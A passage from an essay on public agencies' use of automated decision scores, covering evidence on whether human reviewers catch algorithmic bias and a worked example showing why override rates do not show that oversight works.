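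New Zealand's standard for automated decisions tells the ministry to add "substantial human involvement" if it can't remove or sufficiently reduce bias in an automated process. The decision then no longer counts as automated, so the ministry can keep using the biased output. That might work if the person involved can recognise the bias. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions, and found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one.

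The best evidence against Green's view comes from child protection. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared Allegheny County's decisions with those the software would have made alone. The gap between Black and white children's investigation rates would have been 20 percent under the software alone, but was 9 percent under the workers. The workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what the software missed. The Colorado trial suggests that giving workers a score while leaving them free to decide can even reduce harm to children.

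These successes don't refute Green, because they didn't come from a rule requiring human involvement. The workers had records the score lacked, time to read them, and in Colorado no default to overcome. An Australian aged care assessor has some of the same knowledge but can't use it to change the level. Requiring evidence in advance, as Green proposes, would distinguish the two cases. The Austrian court applied a weaker test when it accepted instructions, training and monitoring as enough, without figures on what advisers did.

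### Why an override rate is not enough

Agencies often try to show that oversight works by counting overrides, because the software records them automatically. Suppose two offices each decide 1,000 cases, and in each office the score is wrong in 50 cases and officials override 50 scores. Assume that overriding a wrong score fixes it and overriding a right one creates an error.

| | Office A | Office B |
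|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong scores corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Right scores overridden | 10 | 45 |
| Errors left or created | 20 | 90 |

Without overrides, each office would have made 50 errors. With the same override rate, Office A's officials cut that number by more than half, while Office B's nearly doubled it.

A low override rate may mean that the score is excellent or that officials have stopped questioning it, and a high rate may mean careful work or algorithm aversion. The rate also leaves out officials who change an answer to get the result they want, as Polish counsellors did. If managers set a minimum rate, officials can meet it by changing cases where the result matters little.

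The useful figures are the share of wrong scores that officials corrected and the share of right scores that they left alone. In the example, Office A corrected 80 percent of the wrong scores and Office B corrected 10 percent. To estimate these shares, an agency has to find out which scores were wrong, including among those that officials accepted without comment. If 5 percent of scores are wrong, a random sample of 200 cases will contain only about ten wrong scores. The agency would need a larger sample, or planted files, to tell the two offices apart with much confidence.
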